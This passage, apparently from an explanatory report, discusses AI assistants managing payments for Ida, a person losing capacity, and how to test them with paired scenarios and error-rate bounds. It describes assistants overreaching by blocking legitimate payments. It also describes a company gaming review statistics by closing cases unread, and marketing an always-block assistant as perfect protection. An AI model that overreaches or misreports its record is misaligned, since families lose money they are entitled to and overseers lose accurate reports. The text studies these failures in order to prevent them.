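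The courts are still working out the details of the new test. By early November, most decisions under it depended on their own facts and did not bind other courts (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *Post-AGNI case tracker*, 2026). The first detailed ruling on hospital treatment was reported only on November 28 (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI*, 2026). Leaving the scheme does not end all legal protection. *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) describes a judge considering what twin sisters who were not deprived of their liberty were still owed under the right to private and family life.

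An assistant's maker should be wary of borrowing the idea that a person who seems content has consented. Ida's silence about a payment block shouldn't renew it, since she may have given up. It is much safer to infer an objection from unhappiness, so if she is plainly unhappy about the block, a human should review it, even if she no longer has the capacity to formally grant or withdraw powers.

The company also has to match the number of holds its assistants place to the number its staff can review. Suppose the assistants place 1,000 holds a day and staff can review 800. The queue grows by 200 a day, so after 30 days it contains 6,000 cases, or seven and a half days' work. If holds last until someone reviews them, honest customers then wait more than a week for their money. If holds lapse after a day, a fifth of them end without review. Hiring more staff or placing fewer holds would help,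 but closing cases unread would only improve the company's statistics.

Three measures would make that last option harder. The company can publish the share of cases that a reviewer examined, separately from the share it closed. It can review a random sample along with the complaints, to find wrongful blocks that nobody protested. It can also slip in cases it knows to be wrong. If reviewers approve 45 of 50 such cases, they are not checking much.

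### Testing for overreach and neglect

Before real people use an assistant, the company can find many of its mistakes by testing it on pairs of scenarios that differ in one fact. The assistant should respond differently when that fact matters.

| Fact that changes | Milder response is right | Stronger response is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ida's capacity | After a warning, Ida explains that a thief could be using Paul's number, and still wants to pay | After the same warning and patient help, she can't say who is asking or why |
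| The danger | The money would go to an account Paul has used for years | The money would go to a stranger's account opened yesterday |
| Paul's guilt | Paul sends a repair bill, and the garage confirms it | Paul sends the same bill, and the garage says it is a forgery |

In the first pair, the assistant should send the payment in one case and keep it on hold and call a reviewer in the other. In the second pair, only the stranger's account justifies a hold. In the third, only the forgery justifies passing evidence about Paul to a reviewer.

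The assistant has to be able to see the changed fact. If the garage has closed and the real and forged bills look identical, the assistant has no sound basis for telling a guilty Paul from an innocent one, and it should treat them alike. A test that rewarded it for telling them apart would reward guesses, perhaps based on his name or spelling. Testers should therefore add pairs in which only such details change, and count any difference in the response as an error.

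They should also count oversteps and failures to act separately. Suppose two assistants each face 200 scenarios, half of which call for the stronger response. The first oversteps 18 times and fails to act twice, and the second does the reverse. Both are right 90% of the time, but the first would be a nuisance to thousands of families, while the second would let more thefts through. An assistant that always blocked the payment would score 50% overall but never fail to act, so a company that reported only failures to act could advertise it as perfect protection.

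How many trials are enough depends on how rare the error has to be. If the true rate of overreach is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 trials, that is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

A system that overreaches at least 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. If a system passes all 300, testers can say with 95% confidence that it overreaches less than about 1% of the time in the kinds of situation they tested. For *n* trials without an error, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. To get below 0.1%, which seems a more suitable limit for reports to the police, testers would need about 3,000 trials without an error.

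A single overreach in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. With one overreach, the testers need 473 trials to keep the limit below 1%. They must choose the number of trials in advance, because a company that starts again after every overreach will eventually get 300 trials without one by luck.

The trials also have to be independent. Ten rewordings of the same message from Paul may all produce the same answer for the same reason. If 300 trials consist of 30 situations repeated ten times, and each situation always gives the same result, the testers have in effect run only 30 trials, and the limit is about 9.5%.

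Pooling can hide a weakness too. If the 300 clean trials contain 100 each on capacity, danger and guilt, the upper limit on the error rate for any one of them is about 3%. To get each limit below 1%, the testers need 300 pairs for each fact, or 1,800 scenarios in all. Half of these scenarios test for overreach and half for failure to act, so the same pairs set a limit on both error rates.

Even a rate of 1% may be too high for a widely used product. The company should suspend a power if the random sample of real cases shows more overreach than the tests did. Whenever the company replaces the underlying model, it should repeat the tests before the new model is used under Ida's mandate.
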